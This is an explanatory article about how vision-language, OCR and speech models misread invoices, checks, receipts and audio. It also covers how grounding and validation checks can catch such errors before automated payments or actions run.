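# Checking the outputs of multimodal AI models before they trigger automated actions

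## From image or recording to automated action

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, sound and text. The most common type, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text and produces text. Businesses now connect multimodal models to other software, so that the model's text about a scanned invoice, a phone call or a screenshot triggers a payment, an order or a mouse click. The models read such inputs well, but they make mistakes that often look just like correct answers. Whoever builds such a system has to decide whether to check the model's text before the action runs, and whether to do so with a rule, a lookup in another record, a confidence score or a person.

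### How a picture or a recording becomes text

Most current VLMs have three parts, described in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine reading. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts those vectors into the format that a language model takes as input. The language model then writes text from them. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, has this design (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

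*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 reduces an image to 256 vectors, called "visual tokens". The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels a side, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so each token represents a square of 56 pixels a side. If the image is a whole A4 page fitted to that height, each square is nearly two centimetres tall and covers about four lines of ordinary print. Other models keep more tokens, such as Qwen3-VL, which produces 784 from the same image by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Many systems also cut a page into tiles and encode each tile separately. The vectors hold learned features, which are much richer than an average colour, so they can preserve a lot of fine detail.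 But the language model receives only the vectors, not the pixels, so it cannot recover detail the encoder has lost.

Sound goes through much the same process. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a Tencent model that converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and then turns the spectrogram into vectors. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces 25 vectors per second, so each covers 40 milliseconds of speech.

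The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything written so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For an input *x* (the picture and the instructions together) and an answer of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

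In each factor, the input appears after the bar, and from the second factor on, so does the text so far. The answer therefore depends on both the picture and which words usually follow one another, which the model learned from enormous amounts of text. If a letter ends with "Yours" and then a smudge, the model will probably write "sincerely" and will probably be right. If the smudge covers the fourth digit of a bank account number, knowing which words usually follow one another hardly helps. The model still has to produce a token, and a wrong digit looks as clear in the output as a right one.

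### OCR, and how it differs from a VLM

Optical character recognition (OCR), the older way to get text out of an image, converts printed or handwritten text into characters, usually with their positions. In the 1950s, dedicated machines did this by matching letter shapes against stored templates. A modern OCR toolkit typically uses a detector to find the regions of a page that contain text and a recogniser to convert each region into characters. The output is a list of strings, each with the coordinates of its bounding box.

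After OCR, another program has to work out which of the eleven numbers on a page is the total, using only what OCR passed on. *GutenOCR* (2026) describes text that the OCR step misses as "effectively invisible" to the text-only systems after it. A VLM can do both jobs at once, taking the page and a question and returning the total. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares extraction methods on bank checks and insurance forms, describes the appeal of getting the needed values straight from the image, with no separate OCR stage.

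Li and colleagues note that when a generative model converts a page directly to formatted text, the result generally doesn't link passages to their places in the image. Boxes marking those places make errors easier to spot, because invented text shows up as a box over an empty part of the page and missing text as a gap between boxes. Some newer models do return coordinates. Tencent's model, for example, attaches a box to each element of a page and start and end times to each stretch of a recording. But these coordinates are also generated text, so they can be wrong. Whether an output cites a location is also a separate question from whether it is "grounded", which roughly means that the evidence supports it.

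Traditional OCR systems and VLMs also fail differently. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading or Guessing?* by rendering scrambled Ancient Greek and Arabic text as clean images and scoring each system against the scrambled text. Scrambling should barely affect a system that relies only on the image. Shuffling whole words had little effect. Scrambling the characters as heavily as the test allowed raised the median share of wrong characters by 2.5 to 6 percentage points for the two traditional OCR systems and by 10.5 to 42 points for the five VLMs.

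That pattern is consistent with a model "repairing" odd text into something more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that VLMs may also cope badly with unfamiliar strings. A follow-up on the Greek pages looked at how probable each token would have been without the image, and the results differed by model. olmOCR-2-7B relied less on the image when it substituted a fluent wrong word than when it confused similar-looking characters, while Qwen3-VL-8B relied on it more. These are all small open models, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

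Even so, VLMs are not less accurate overall. On real scans of Greek books, the best VLM in the same study tied with the best traditional system at a median character error rate of 4.1%, and the other traditional system did worse than most of the VLMs. Context helps when the page is clean and the language is ordinary. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on historical documents from Uruguay, argues that the same reliance on context can become a liability when the scan is badly degraded. Many systems combine the two approaches by using a layout stage to find the regions of the page and a VLM to read them one by one.

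### Why a program needs fields

Suppose a VLM looks at an invoice and writes: "The total appears to be €1,250, though part of it may already have been paid." An accountant can work with that, but a payment program needs the amount as a number in a place specified in advance. The usual solution is structured output, in which the model writes a record made of named fields, such as "invoice total". Most systems write the record in JSON, a simple text format for data. A schema, itself a machine-readable document, specifies which fields the record must have and what type of value each one holds. JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* explains that schemas are needed because the same information about a person can take many equally valid forms, and the form must be known when an application requests a record.

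Converting the sentence about the invoice into a field containing 1250.00 removes both expressions of doubt ("appears" and "may already"). Unless the designer adds a field for uncertainty, the downstream program receives only the number.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer constrained decoding, which enforces the schema while the model writes. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains how it works. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar, which at each step rules out any token that would break the format. For example, only a number can follow the label "invoice total". This works very well for format, at least with schemas of moderate size, but in the same paper's tests a 369-field schema for company filings produced no valid records. Constrained decoding also doesn't ensure that the number is correct, since 1250.00 and 7250.00 both fit the grammar.

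OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model will try to fill the schema even when the input is unrelated to it. This can lead to hallucination, meaning content that nothing in the input supports. The problem arises partly because the schema has to mark every field as required, so the model always returns something for each one. A developer who wants the model to be able to answer "not on the page" must explicitly allow an empty value.

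Tool use, also known as function calling, applies the same method to actions. A developer lists the available operations, each with a name and a schema for its details. The model then writes a structured call, such as the name of a payment function with an account and an amount. As Real Python's *tool use* entry explains, the calling application carries out the operation for client-side tools. Ordinary software therefore receives the proposed call before anything has happened and can still refuse it.

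### The stages of a pipeline

That moment is one of six stages that most of these systems share, whatever the input. First, a scanner, microphone or screenshot captures the evidence, and anything it misses is unavailable to every later stage. Second, OCR, a VLM or both read the evidence. Third, the system produces a structured proposal, which is a filled-in record or a function call. A VLM often does the second and third stages in one step.

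The fourth stage is the check, which can take almost any form or be left out entirely. The document pipeline in *MADP* (2026), for instance, can have several language models extract the same fields, give values on which they agree a higher confidence score, and flag disagreements for human review. In the fifth stage, conventional software performs the action. The last stage is to record the original input, the model's output, the result of the check and the action taken. When an error surfaces, someone can use this record to find other documents that went wrong in the same way.

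Here are three cases from start to finish.

- An accounts office scans an invoice, a VLM fills in the supplier, amount and bank account, software tests the fields against some rules, the bank transfer goes out, and the ledger stores the entry with the scan attached.
- A restaurant's phone line records a caller, a model turns the speech into dishes and quantities, the ordering program looks up each dish on the menu, the kitchen receives the ticket, and the system files the order next to the recording.
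- A screen agent (a model that operates software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes) takes a screenshot, locates the "Submit" button, proposes a click at its coordinates, a control program tests the click against its list of permitted actions, the click goes through, and a log keeps the screenshots from before and after.

Unlike the other two, the screen agent works from input that its own actions change. It bases each new proposal on a screenshot taken after the previous action, so a wrong click can also cause errors in the steps that follow.

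### What changes when the output acts

Straight-through processing means acting on an extracted record without human review. The term comes from securities trading and payments, where it described transactions that ran from order to settlement without manual steps. It is attractive because it saves money. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, report in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* that manual verification of extracted fields still makes up most of the cost per document in most financial institutions.

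Older straight-through processing had an accidental safeguard. A payment message with a missing field or a typing error dropped out of the automatic stream, and a clerk repaired it. A model whose output must follow a schema hardly ever produces a malformed message, so a misread amount is correctly formatted and goes straight through. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may question an electricity bill of €12,500 for a small flat, but a payment program will process it unless somebody has written a rule for that case.

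Volume also matters, because even a low error rate can lead to many wrong payments. The world produces an estimated 550 billion invoices a year, according to *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026). If a firm handles 20,000 invoices a month with a model that gets the total wrong on one in 200, it will make 100 wrong payments a month. The problem is worse if the errors aren't random, and they may well not be. Jin and colleagues had models read each document five times and found that many of the errors were systematic, with the same wrong value coming back every time. If a supplier's layout leads the model to take the customer number for the invoice number, it may do so on every invoice that supplier sends. An average accuracy figure doesn't show this kind of error, and running the same model again doesn't reveal it either.

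How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense once the error is discovered, and irreversible otherwise. Saving a draft is reversible, for example, while sending an email is not. Many actions become irreversible with time. An office can cancel a transfer that is still in the evening queue, but once the money has reached a stranger's account, getting it back depends on the stranger and the banks. A restaurant can change an order until the cooking starts. Other actions are irreversible immediately, such as an automated gun alert that sends armed police to a school. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the error in time to undo the action.

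A misread digit that is harmless in a draft can be ruinous in a transfer. Besides using a better model, designers can therefore delay the action so that it stays reversible for longer, or pause just before it becomes irreversible. Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, supports the second option with an "interrupt", which halts the model's run of tool calls and returns control to the developer's code, for example to have the user confirm a risky action.

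## What it means for an output to be grounded

People call an output "grounded" when some evidence supports it, but the word covers at least four different properties. Suppose a model extracts a total of 1210.00 from an invoice that shows a subtotal of €1,000, tax of €210 and a total of €1,210.

- Input support: the claim follows from what the model received. The page shows a total of €1,210, so this claim has input support.
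- Location: the claim comes with the place in the input that supports it. On a page this is usually a box around the figure, and in a recording it is a start and end time.
- Outside agreement: the claim matches a record kept elsewhere, such as the purchase order for the goods or the bank account on file for the supplier.
- Target: an action reaches the thing it was meant for, and that thing exists. A click meant for the "Submit" button has to fall on the "Submit" button.

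A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so it helps to check which one "grounded" refers to in a given product or paper.

### A formal definition of input support

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, define the lack of input support formally. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, and *G* the set of everything that someone could derive from *x*. Then

Hallucinated(*y* | *x*) = 1 if *y* contains any claim that is not in *G*, and 0 otherwise.

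An output is hallucinated if it makes at least one claim that the input contradicts or does not support. Checking whether each claim can be derived from the input covers both cases, because a claim that the input contradicts cannot be derived from it unless the input also contradicts itself, as a badly made invoice may.

The word "any" makes the definition strict, so a record of forty fields counts as hallucinated if one is invented. That is a harsh way to score a model, but about right when the record will be used to make a payment. The definition is also fairly generous, because "derive" allows claims that the input doesn't state outright, with no limit on how much arithmetic or reasoning it takes to reach them.

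To apply the definition, someone has to split the output into single claims and judge each one. Yang and colleagues do this for descriptions of photos, video clips and everyday sounds, and a description of a photo contains 4.2 claims on average. A structured record is already split, since each field is a claim. The field's name is part of the claim, so an "invoice total" field with the value 1210.00 means that the total of this invoice is €1,210, not just that the figure appears somewhere on the page.

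The paper sorts hallucinations into four types. An object error adds something that isn't there, such as an extra line item on an invoice. An attribute error gives a real thing the wrong property, such as a quantity of 8 instead of 3. A relation error gets the connection between things wrong. An event error misreports what happened, such as by keeping a dish in a phone order after the caller has cancelled it.

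Judging whether the input supports an output is itself error-prone. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,000 samples by keeping only those on which three annotators fully agreed, which excluded about 24% of the candidates. They measured their detector, which combines the votes of several large models, using F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It scored 83 out of 100 on descriptions of images, 77 on video and 74 on sound. Object errors were the easiest to detect and relation errors the hardest. The benchmark contains no business documents, so these figures may not apply to invoices.

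The definition requires only that the input support the output. The output does not have to include a bounding box, match any ledger, or lead to a successful click.

### Five test cases

The four properties come apart in the following cases.

| Case | What fails | Is the output true? |
|---|---|---|
| A total of €1,310 that appears nowhere on the page | Input support, and location with it | No |
| The subtotal of €1,000 returned as the total | Input support, although the figure is on the page | No |
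| A correct sum that the page does not print | Location, if it has to be a single place | Yes |
| A faithful reading of a forged invoice | Outside agreement | True of the page, false of the debt |
| The right button named, but the click landing beside it | Target | The name is true, and the click misses |

The invented total is the clearest hallucination, and it would still be one if it were correct, because it has no input support. Suppose a coffee stain hides every amount on the invoice and the model happens to guess the correct total, €1,210. A payment system should still reject it, because the same kind of guess will usually be wrong on other stained invoices.

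Whether the subtotal is grounded depends on how the claim is stated. The figure 1,000.00 is on the page, so a program that searches for the extracted value will find it, and a box drawn around it will look correct. But the model has given €1,000 as the total, and nobody can derive that from the page. This looks like what *OmniHallu* calls a relation error, since the model has attached a real figure to the wrong label.

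A correct sum can be grounded even if it appears nowhere on the page. An order form might list items at €400, €350 and €250 without giving a total. The model's total of €1,000 can be derived from those prices, so it counts as grounded under the formal definition, but a search for "1,000" finds nothing, and marking the evidence takes three boxes instead of one. Tests of location tend to avoid such cases. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about document pages, left out questions whose evidence lies in several regions. A plain search can also fail when only the format of a value has changed. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that adds boxes to extracted values, reports that text matching found no match for 688 of 1,263 values in one currency field because the extractor had rewritten them in a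 standard form.

An output can be faithful to its input without being true. If a model copies a fraudster's account number exactly as printed on a forged invoice, it has made no reading error, but its output is wrong about whom the firm owes. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) calls agreement with the input "faithfulness" and agreement with established world knowledge "factuality", and counts a failure of either as hallucination. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts conflicts with common sense as hallucination.

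These wider definitions don't cover the forgery either, because they refer to general knowledge, such as what a famous landmark or a diseased lung on an X-ray looks like, and a supplier's account number is in the firm's own files. They are also a problem when the input is wrong. If an invoice is dated 31 April, copying the date conflicts with the calendar and changing it to 30 April conflicts with the page, so either output is a hallucination under the survey's definition. For an accounts office, it seems better for the model to copy the date and for a separate check to reject it, because a silent correction hides that something is odd about the invoice.

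The model's output for the click has two parts, the words "click Submit" and a pair of coordinates, and only the words are grounded. The computer acts on a screen agent's coordinates, so if they are wrong, the action is wrong. By contrast, if a model extracts the right total but draws its box in the wrong place, the payment is still correct.

### Does showing the evidence make an output trustworthy?

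Some systems highlight the region of the page that an extracted value is supposed to come from. It is tempting to conclude that a value with a highlighted region is safe to act on. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system points to a region of the input.
2. That region is the one that bears on the claim.
3. The model took the value from that region.
4. The region supports the whole claim, including the role the value plays.
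5. What the input states is true.

Pointing to some region is easy, but pointing to the right one is harder. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, asked 20 models 1,897 questions about PDF documents that averaged 41 pages, and required a box with each answer. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but only 59.0% of its responses combined a correct answer with acceptable evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 76.0%, and the best open model reached 22.5%. (The two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable, because answers could earn partial credit.)

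Imprecisely drawn edges accounted for at most 5% of the failures, while 35% to 52% involved the wrong page or the wrong element on the right page. The rest were wrong answers. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Training can also help. After De Grandis and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on their data, it located evidence better than general-purpose models four times its size.

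Even a correct box doesn't show that the model took the value from that region, because the box may be drawn after the value is extracted. In VERDICT, Gemini 3 Flash first extracts the values. A second, much smaller model then receives the page and the finished values and draws a box for each, so the boxes cannot have influenced the values. After fine-tuning, the second model found the right region for 85% of fields on the kinds of document it had trained on, and for 59% and 70% on two unfamiliar kinds of form. Harikrishnan and colleagues give the value and the box separate confidence scores, since either can be right when the other is wrong.

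The same thing can happen unseen inside a single model. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to say so. The citation is correct, but the document did not produce the answer. The paper calls such a citation "post-rationalized".

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens in text. They took questions that models had answered with the help of retrieved passages, replaced a value in the passages (usually a date) with a false one, and asked again. A model that relies on the passages should now give the false value. If it repeats the original, which no retrieved passage still contains, the answer must come from memory. Across six fairly small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could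 classify came from memory. The four models that regularly cited passages attached citations to between 89% and 100% of these answers, about as often as to their other answers. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory.

The questions tested general knowledge, where memory helps a lot. A model can't remember the total of an invoice it has never seen, but it may well remember a large supplier's address, and might then miss that the supplier has moved.

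*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for images. It studied two models that zoom in on parts of a picture while they reason. When the researchers replaced the zoomed-in crops with crops of the wrong place, accuracy on a benchmark of small details in large images fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Planting mistakes in the models' written reasoning lowered it by 13 and 8 points. The models still had the full picture, so they may have seen the answer there. But a user who looked at the crops to find out what an answer was based on would have been misled. A new training method that rewarded crops sufficient to answer the question made the answers depend somewhat more on the crops.

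Rewarding search agents for correct answers doesn't seem to reduce post-rationalised citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with the models they started from, on four datasets each. Training had rewarded all three for correct final answers, and R-Search for intermediate steps too. None of the twelve comparisons showed a measurable drop in post-rationalised citations, and one, for R-Search, showed a rise.

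If the region does support the value, this hardly matters to someone who opens the page and reads the box, because they can see whether the total is €1,210. It matters when nobody checks, because the system then treats the presence of a box as a sign that the model read the page properly, and on this evidence it is a poor sign.

There is a more direct test, which is to cover the region and see whether the model still favours its answer. De Grandis and colleagues used this to find the evidence for each answer in their benchmark. They measured a model's perplexity *ρ*, which is low when the model finds the answer probable, and gave each region *Q* the score

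Δ(*Q*) = log *ρ*(page with *Q* covered) − log *ρ*(whole page)

The region with the highest score counts as the evidence, provided that score clears a threshold and is clearly above the second-highest. In a repeat of the test with a different model, covering the chosen region made the answer less probable in 89% of examples, and the average effect was four times that of covering a random region. The method needs an extra run of the model for every region and access to its token probabilities.

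Grounding also can't establish that the answer is right. If a model returns the subtotal as the total, covering the subtotal line would confirm that the figure came from there, but the answer would still be wrong. Jin and colleagues at the bank OCBC treat a value's absence from the page as a strong sign of error, but they don't treat its presence as enough. Their system also checks whether the value sits where that field usually appears on pages with a similar layout. Fields of the same type are a particular problem. In all six of VERDICT's test settings, confidence scores were worse at separating right values from wrong ones when the schema contained another field of the same type. The shape of the box around the value may matter too, since a tight box around "1,000.00" shows a reviewer only the digits, while a wider one would also include the word "Subtotal".

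The remaining premise is that the input is true, which a bounding box cannot establish. The forged invoice satisfies every other premise, so detecting the forgery requires a record from outside the page.

So the argument doesn't justify acting on an output without checking it, but it does support the weaker claim that evidence makes an output easier to check. A correct box lets a reviewer read one line instead of 41 pages. If the box is wrong, the reviewer can at least see that it doesn't match the value, unless it surrounds the same figure in a place where it means something else.

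### Locating the evidence for an error

A model that checks another model's output has the slightly different job of finding the part of the input that shows the output to be wrong. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests this with pictures and one-sentence descriptions, most of which contain a mistake. The model has to explain the mistake and draw a box around the part of the picture that reveals it. The test set has 2,569 images and 5,606 sentences, with boxes that human annotators drew and reviewers checked.

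The benchmark scores a box by its overlap with the human-drawn box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap is one third, which passes the loosest of the three thresholds, 0.3. Passing the strictest, 0.7, requires a shift of no more than about 18% of the width. The benchmark scores the explanation separately, out of 100.

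| Model | Located at 0.3 (%) | Located at 0.5 (%) | Located at 0.7 (%) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 62 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 23.5 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 52 |
| Baseline fine-tuned on GAVEL | 42.6 | 30.2 | 18.4 | 58 |

GPT-5 was the best of the untrained models at explaining what was wrong, but even at the loosest threshold it failed to locate the error about two-thirds of the time. Its explanation score warrants some caution because GPT-5 also did the grading. It did worst, at 58, on sentences with no mistakes, which suggests that it sometimes reported errors that weren't there. In a payment system, someone would have to clear these false alarms.

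Many of the misses behind the low scores must have been boxes in the wrong place rather than the wrong size, because for most of the models Gao and colleagues examined, the typical box was about as large as the human one. Training on about 35,000 annotated examples raised the baseline's score at the loosest threshold from 15.1% to 42.6%, but raised its explanation score only from 54 to 58.

The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and the pictures are photographs and generated images, where it is often debatable exactly which area counts as evidence. A printed amount has clearer boundaries, so a checking model might do better on invoices. In either kind of image, though, some errors have no obvious location. If a description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, or a record contains a total that isn't on the page, the evidence against the claim is the whole picture or page.

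## Errors in reading a single image or recording

A model can misread a page even when its only other input is the user's request. Errors with images usually occur because the model outputs likely text in place of the text shown, misses fine detail, confuses similar characters, or takes a value from the wrong place. With audio, the best-studied error is a fluent transcript of words that nobody spoke.

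### Writing what usually appears

A model's language prior is its learned expectation of what text comes next. The prior helps the model read "Yours sincerely" when a smudge hides the end, but it causes errors when the model writes what usually appears instead of what is there.

To measure how much the picture contributes to each word, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, ran models twice at every step, once normally and once with the image's vectors set to zero. They gave each candidate token *w* at step *t* the score

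Δₜ(*w*) = log P(*w* | image, text so far) − log P(*w* | blank image, text so far)

A score above zero means the image made the token more probable. A score near zero means the token would have been about as probable without the image. In descriptions of 30 photographs, the average score fell from 0.39 in the first half of the text to 0.07 in the second for the model LLaVA-1.5, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for another model, Shikra. If these are natural logarithms, the image made a typical LLaVA token about 1.5 times as probable in the first half, but only 1.07 times as probable in the second.

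The second half of a long output can still be mostly correct, even if the image has less influence on it. Once a description has mentioned a tennis player holding something, a model can predict the word "racket" with little help from the image, and it will usually be right. The score is also a weak detector of errors. Given one invented object and one real one, it would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All three models in the study are small and date from 2023, and Zhao and colleagues warn that blanking the image separates the image's influence from that of language less cleanly when the image contains text. The study is good evidence that the image's influence can fade within a single answer, but it provides little evidence about how often a current model misreads an invoice.

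Business documents provide clearer examples. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReceiptBench, a collection of 10,656 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills. A professional annotation service labelled 19 fields on each, and the researchers kept 2,000 images for testing. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible one. It also filled in "London" as the place because the receipt had a pound sign. Several models read "$" as US dollars on Canadian or Australian receipts instead of using the seller's address to identify the currency. These guesses are reasonable and would be right on most receipts, so the errors are hard to notice.

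When a receipt's line items didn't add up to its total, some models also occasionally changed a price or added a "Tax" line that wasn't on the receipt, so that the figures matched. A rule that compares the line items with the total would not catch these errors.

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a model not to invent absent values. For each field, they gave a reward of 0.3 for leaving an absent value empty, −0.5 for inventing one, and 0 for missing one that was there. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters made 248 errors that they classed as hallucinations, against 516 for Gemini 3 Pro. The fine-tuned model's most common error, made 849 times, was leaving out a value that was on the receipt. This is probably a good trade-off for a payment system, which can stop a payment when a field is empty but has no such signal when a value is invented.

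Fine-tuning can also create a new prior. *Beyond Accuracy* fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 2,998 synthetic bank checks, all dated 2024. The model did extremely well on unseen checks of the same kind, but it gave the date as 06/05/2024 for all 400 Indian-style checks from another source. A bank that tested the model only on the familiar kind of check would not have found this error.

### Small marks, similar letters and misplaced values

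Other errors occur when the model can't make out small visual details. A 1 and a 7 may differ by only one short stroke, which the image encoder can lose. Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model confused these two digits in invoice numbers and often missed fields altogether on crowded receipts. Both their model and Gemini 3 Pro got the invoice number wrong more often than any other field, probably because context hardly helps in identifying digits.

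Models make similar errors with names. In the bank-check study, mid-sized open models read "Mark Gray" as "Mark Gwazy" and "Zachary Villegas" as "Zachary Villages". The second error may come partly from the models' prior toward familiar words, since "Villages" is an English word.

The study tested how well eleven systems read the payee, amount, date and bank on check images. Its researchers generated 3,748 images with visual disturbance ranging from none to extreme, and held back 750 for testing. F1 scores here run from 0 to 1.

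| System | F1, all fields | F1, date only | Checks with all four fields right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.928 | 0.772 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1, from the image | 0.909 | 0.791 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.468 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.985 | 0.960 | 88.9 |

GPT-5 had the best overall F1 of the commercial systems, but it got at least one field wrong on more than half of the checks. One wrong field makes the whole record wrong, and for the commercial systems that field was usually the date. Several of them returned every string on the check that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst, with 686 wrong dates and 304 correct ones. Five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt, including examples and a stricter format instruction, raised date accuracy only from about 79% to 81%. The fine-tuned models did much better because they had learned which date to copy.

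The study doesn't report results for clean and disturbed images separately, so it's unclear how much of this comes from the visual disturbance. The date problem, at least, looks more like choosing the wrong value than misreading the right one. Real scans can also have heavier rotation and noise than these synthetic ones.

The same study included insurance forms, on which GPT-4.1 scored 93% on ordinary text fields and 48% on nine fields that were mostly checkboxes. A small model fine-tuned on such forms reached 99% on the checkboxes. A tick is a small mark whose meaning depends on which box it is in, so a system can read every word on a form correctly and still report "no" when the applicant ticked "yes".

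On ReceiptBench, every model scored much lower on the table of line items than on the receipt as a whole. The benchmark counts a line item as correct only if its amount matches and its description is close enough, so a correct price next to the wrong description gets no credit. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.74 overall but 0.58 on line items, and GPT-5 had 0.71 and 0.49. The best fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.80 and 0.64. Part of its lead probably comes from learning the benchmark's labelling conventions from thousands of training receipts, whereas the commercial models were given only one example.

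### How reliable the strongest models are

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other commercial models in these tests date from 2025. More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text or image questions that people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

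The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4% among the five models.

If a model is right 96% to 98% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four tries in a row right 85% to 92% of the time (0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85 and 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). The measured consistency scores are close to that. If the errors had come from a few families that a model could never solve, its consistency score would have stayed close to its single-try score. The top five models solved every family at least once, so their remaining failures on these questions seem to be mostly intermittent, with a model failing on one version of a question that it can otherwise answer.

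The consistency figure matters more for automation because an automated system repeatedly asks the same question about slightly different inputs, such as one invoice after another. Intermittent errors are also hard to find in advance. If a firm tests a model on one invoice from each supplier and it reads them all correctly, the firm may conclude that the model can reliably read those layouts, even if it sometimes misreads them. Asking several times and comparing the answers should catch many of these errors, but it won't catch systematic ones like those that Jin and colleagues found in bank documents.

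Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with questions about text and symbols. This may be because the needed detail never reached the language model, but the result doesn't prove it. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on these questions in the six months before the launch in November 2026.

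*HumanSightBench* (2026), a different test published the same month, makes models' vision look worse. It contains 2,876 visual questions, all solvable by people, and the best of the eight models tested solved only 65.6% of them within three tries. The two tests' scores don't contradict each other, because the tests use different questions and cover different models. Together they suggest that how well a model sees depends heavily on what it has to look for, and that a firm can't use either score to infer a model's accuracy on the firm's own documents.

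### Transcribing speech that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can also produce likely text in place of what was recorded. The clearest case is a recording with no speech, where the correct transcript is empty and any words are invented. Most of the research concerns Whisper, a family of open models that OpenAI first released in 2022. Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that developers still download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, partly because it handles 99 languages and has a permissive licence.

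Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, is a language model. When the audio gives no evidence of particular words, the decoder falls back on the language patterns it learned in training and writes something fluent. The training data made this problem worse. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand, so silence or music could be paired with unrelated text, according to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). A common invention is "thank you for watching", a typical last line in a subtitled video. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives the examples of a jackhammer transcribed as "thank you" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

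As a safeguard, Whisper discards a segment's text if the estimated probability that the segment contains no speech is above one threshold and the text's average log-probability is below another. Aparin and colleagues found that this often fails because Whisper can assign a high probability to an invented sentence and a low probability to the segment containing no speech. Zolkepli points out that some popular software for running Whisper leaves out these thresholds.

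The 2026 studies all find high rates of invented text on audio without speech, but the rates vary a lot. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words on 62% of 42 clips of near-silence, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, who counted only text that survived a no-speech filter, got 44%, 76% and 21% on three collections of everyday noises. Aparin and colleagues report about 95% for the same model on one of those collections, a set of street sounds called UrbanSound8K. Much of the difference probably comes from the filters. Aparin and colleagues count a clip as silent only if both of Whisper's numbers indicate silence, which lets more invented text through.

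These error rates don't apply to an ordinary phone call, because callers speak most of the time. Zolkepli also ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections of real recordings and counted clear failures, defined as words transcribed where a separate detector detected no voice, or one token repeated six times or more. The failure rate was 55% for unsegmented YouTube audio with heavy background noise, 2.9% for meetings recorded from a distance, 0.39% for conference calls and 0.01% for carefully prepared read speech. The rate for a restaurant's phone line, with callers on hold and a noisy kitchen, could fall almost anywhere in the lower part of that range.

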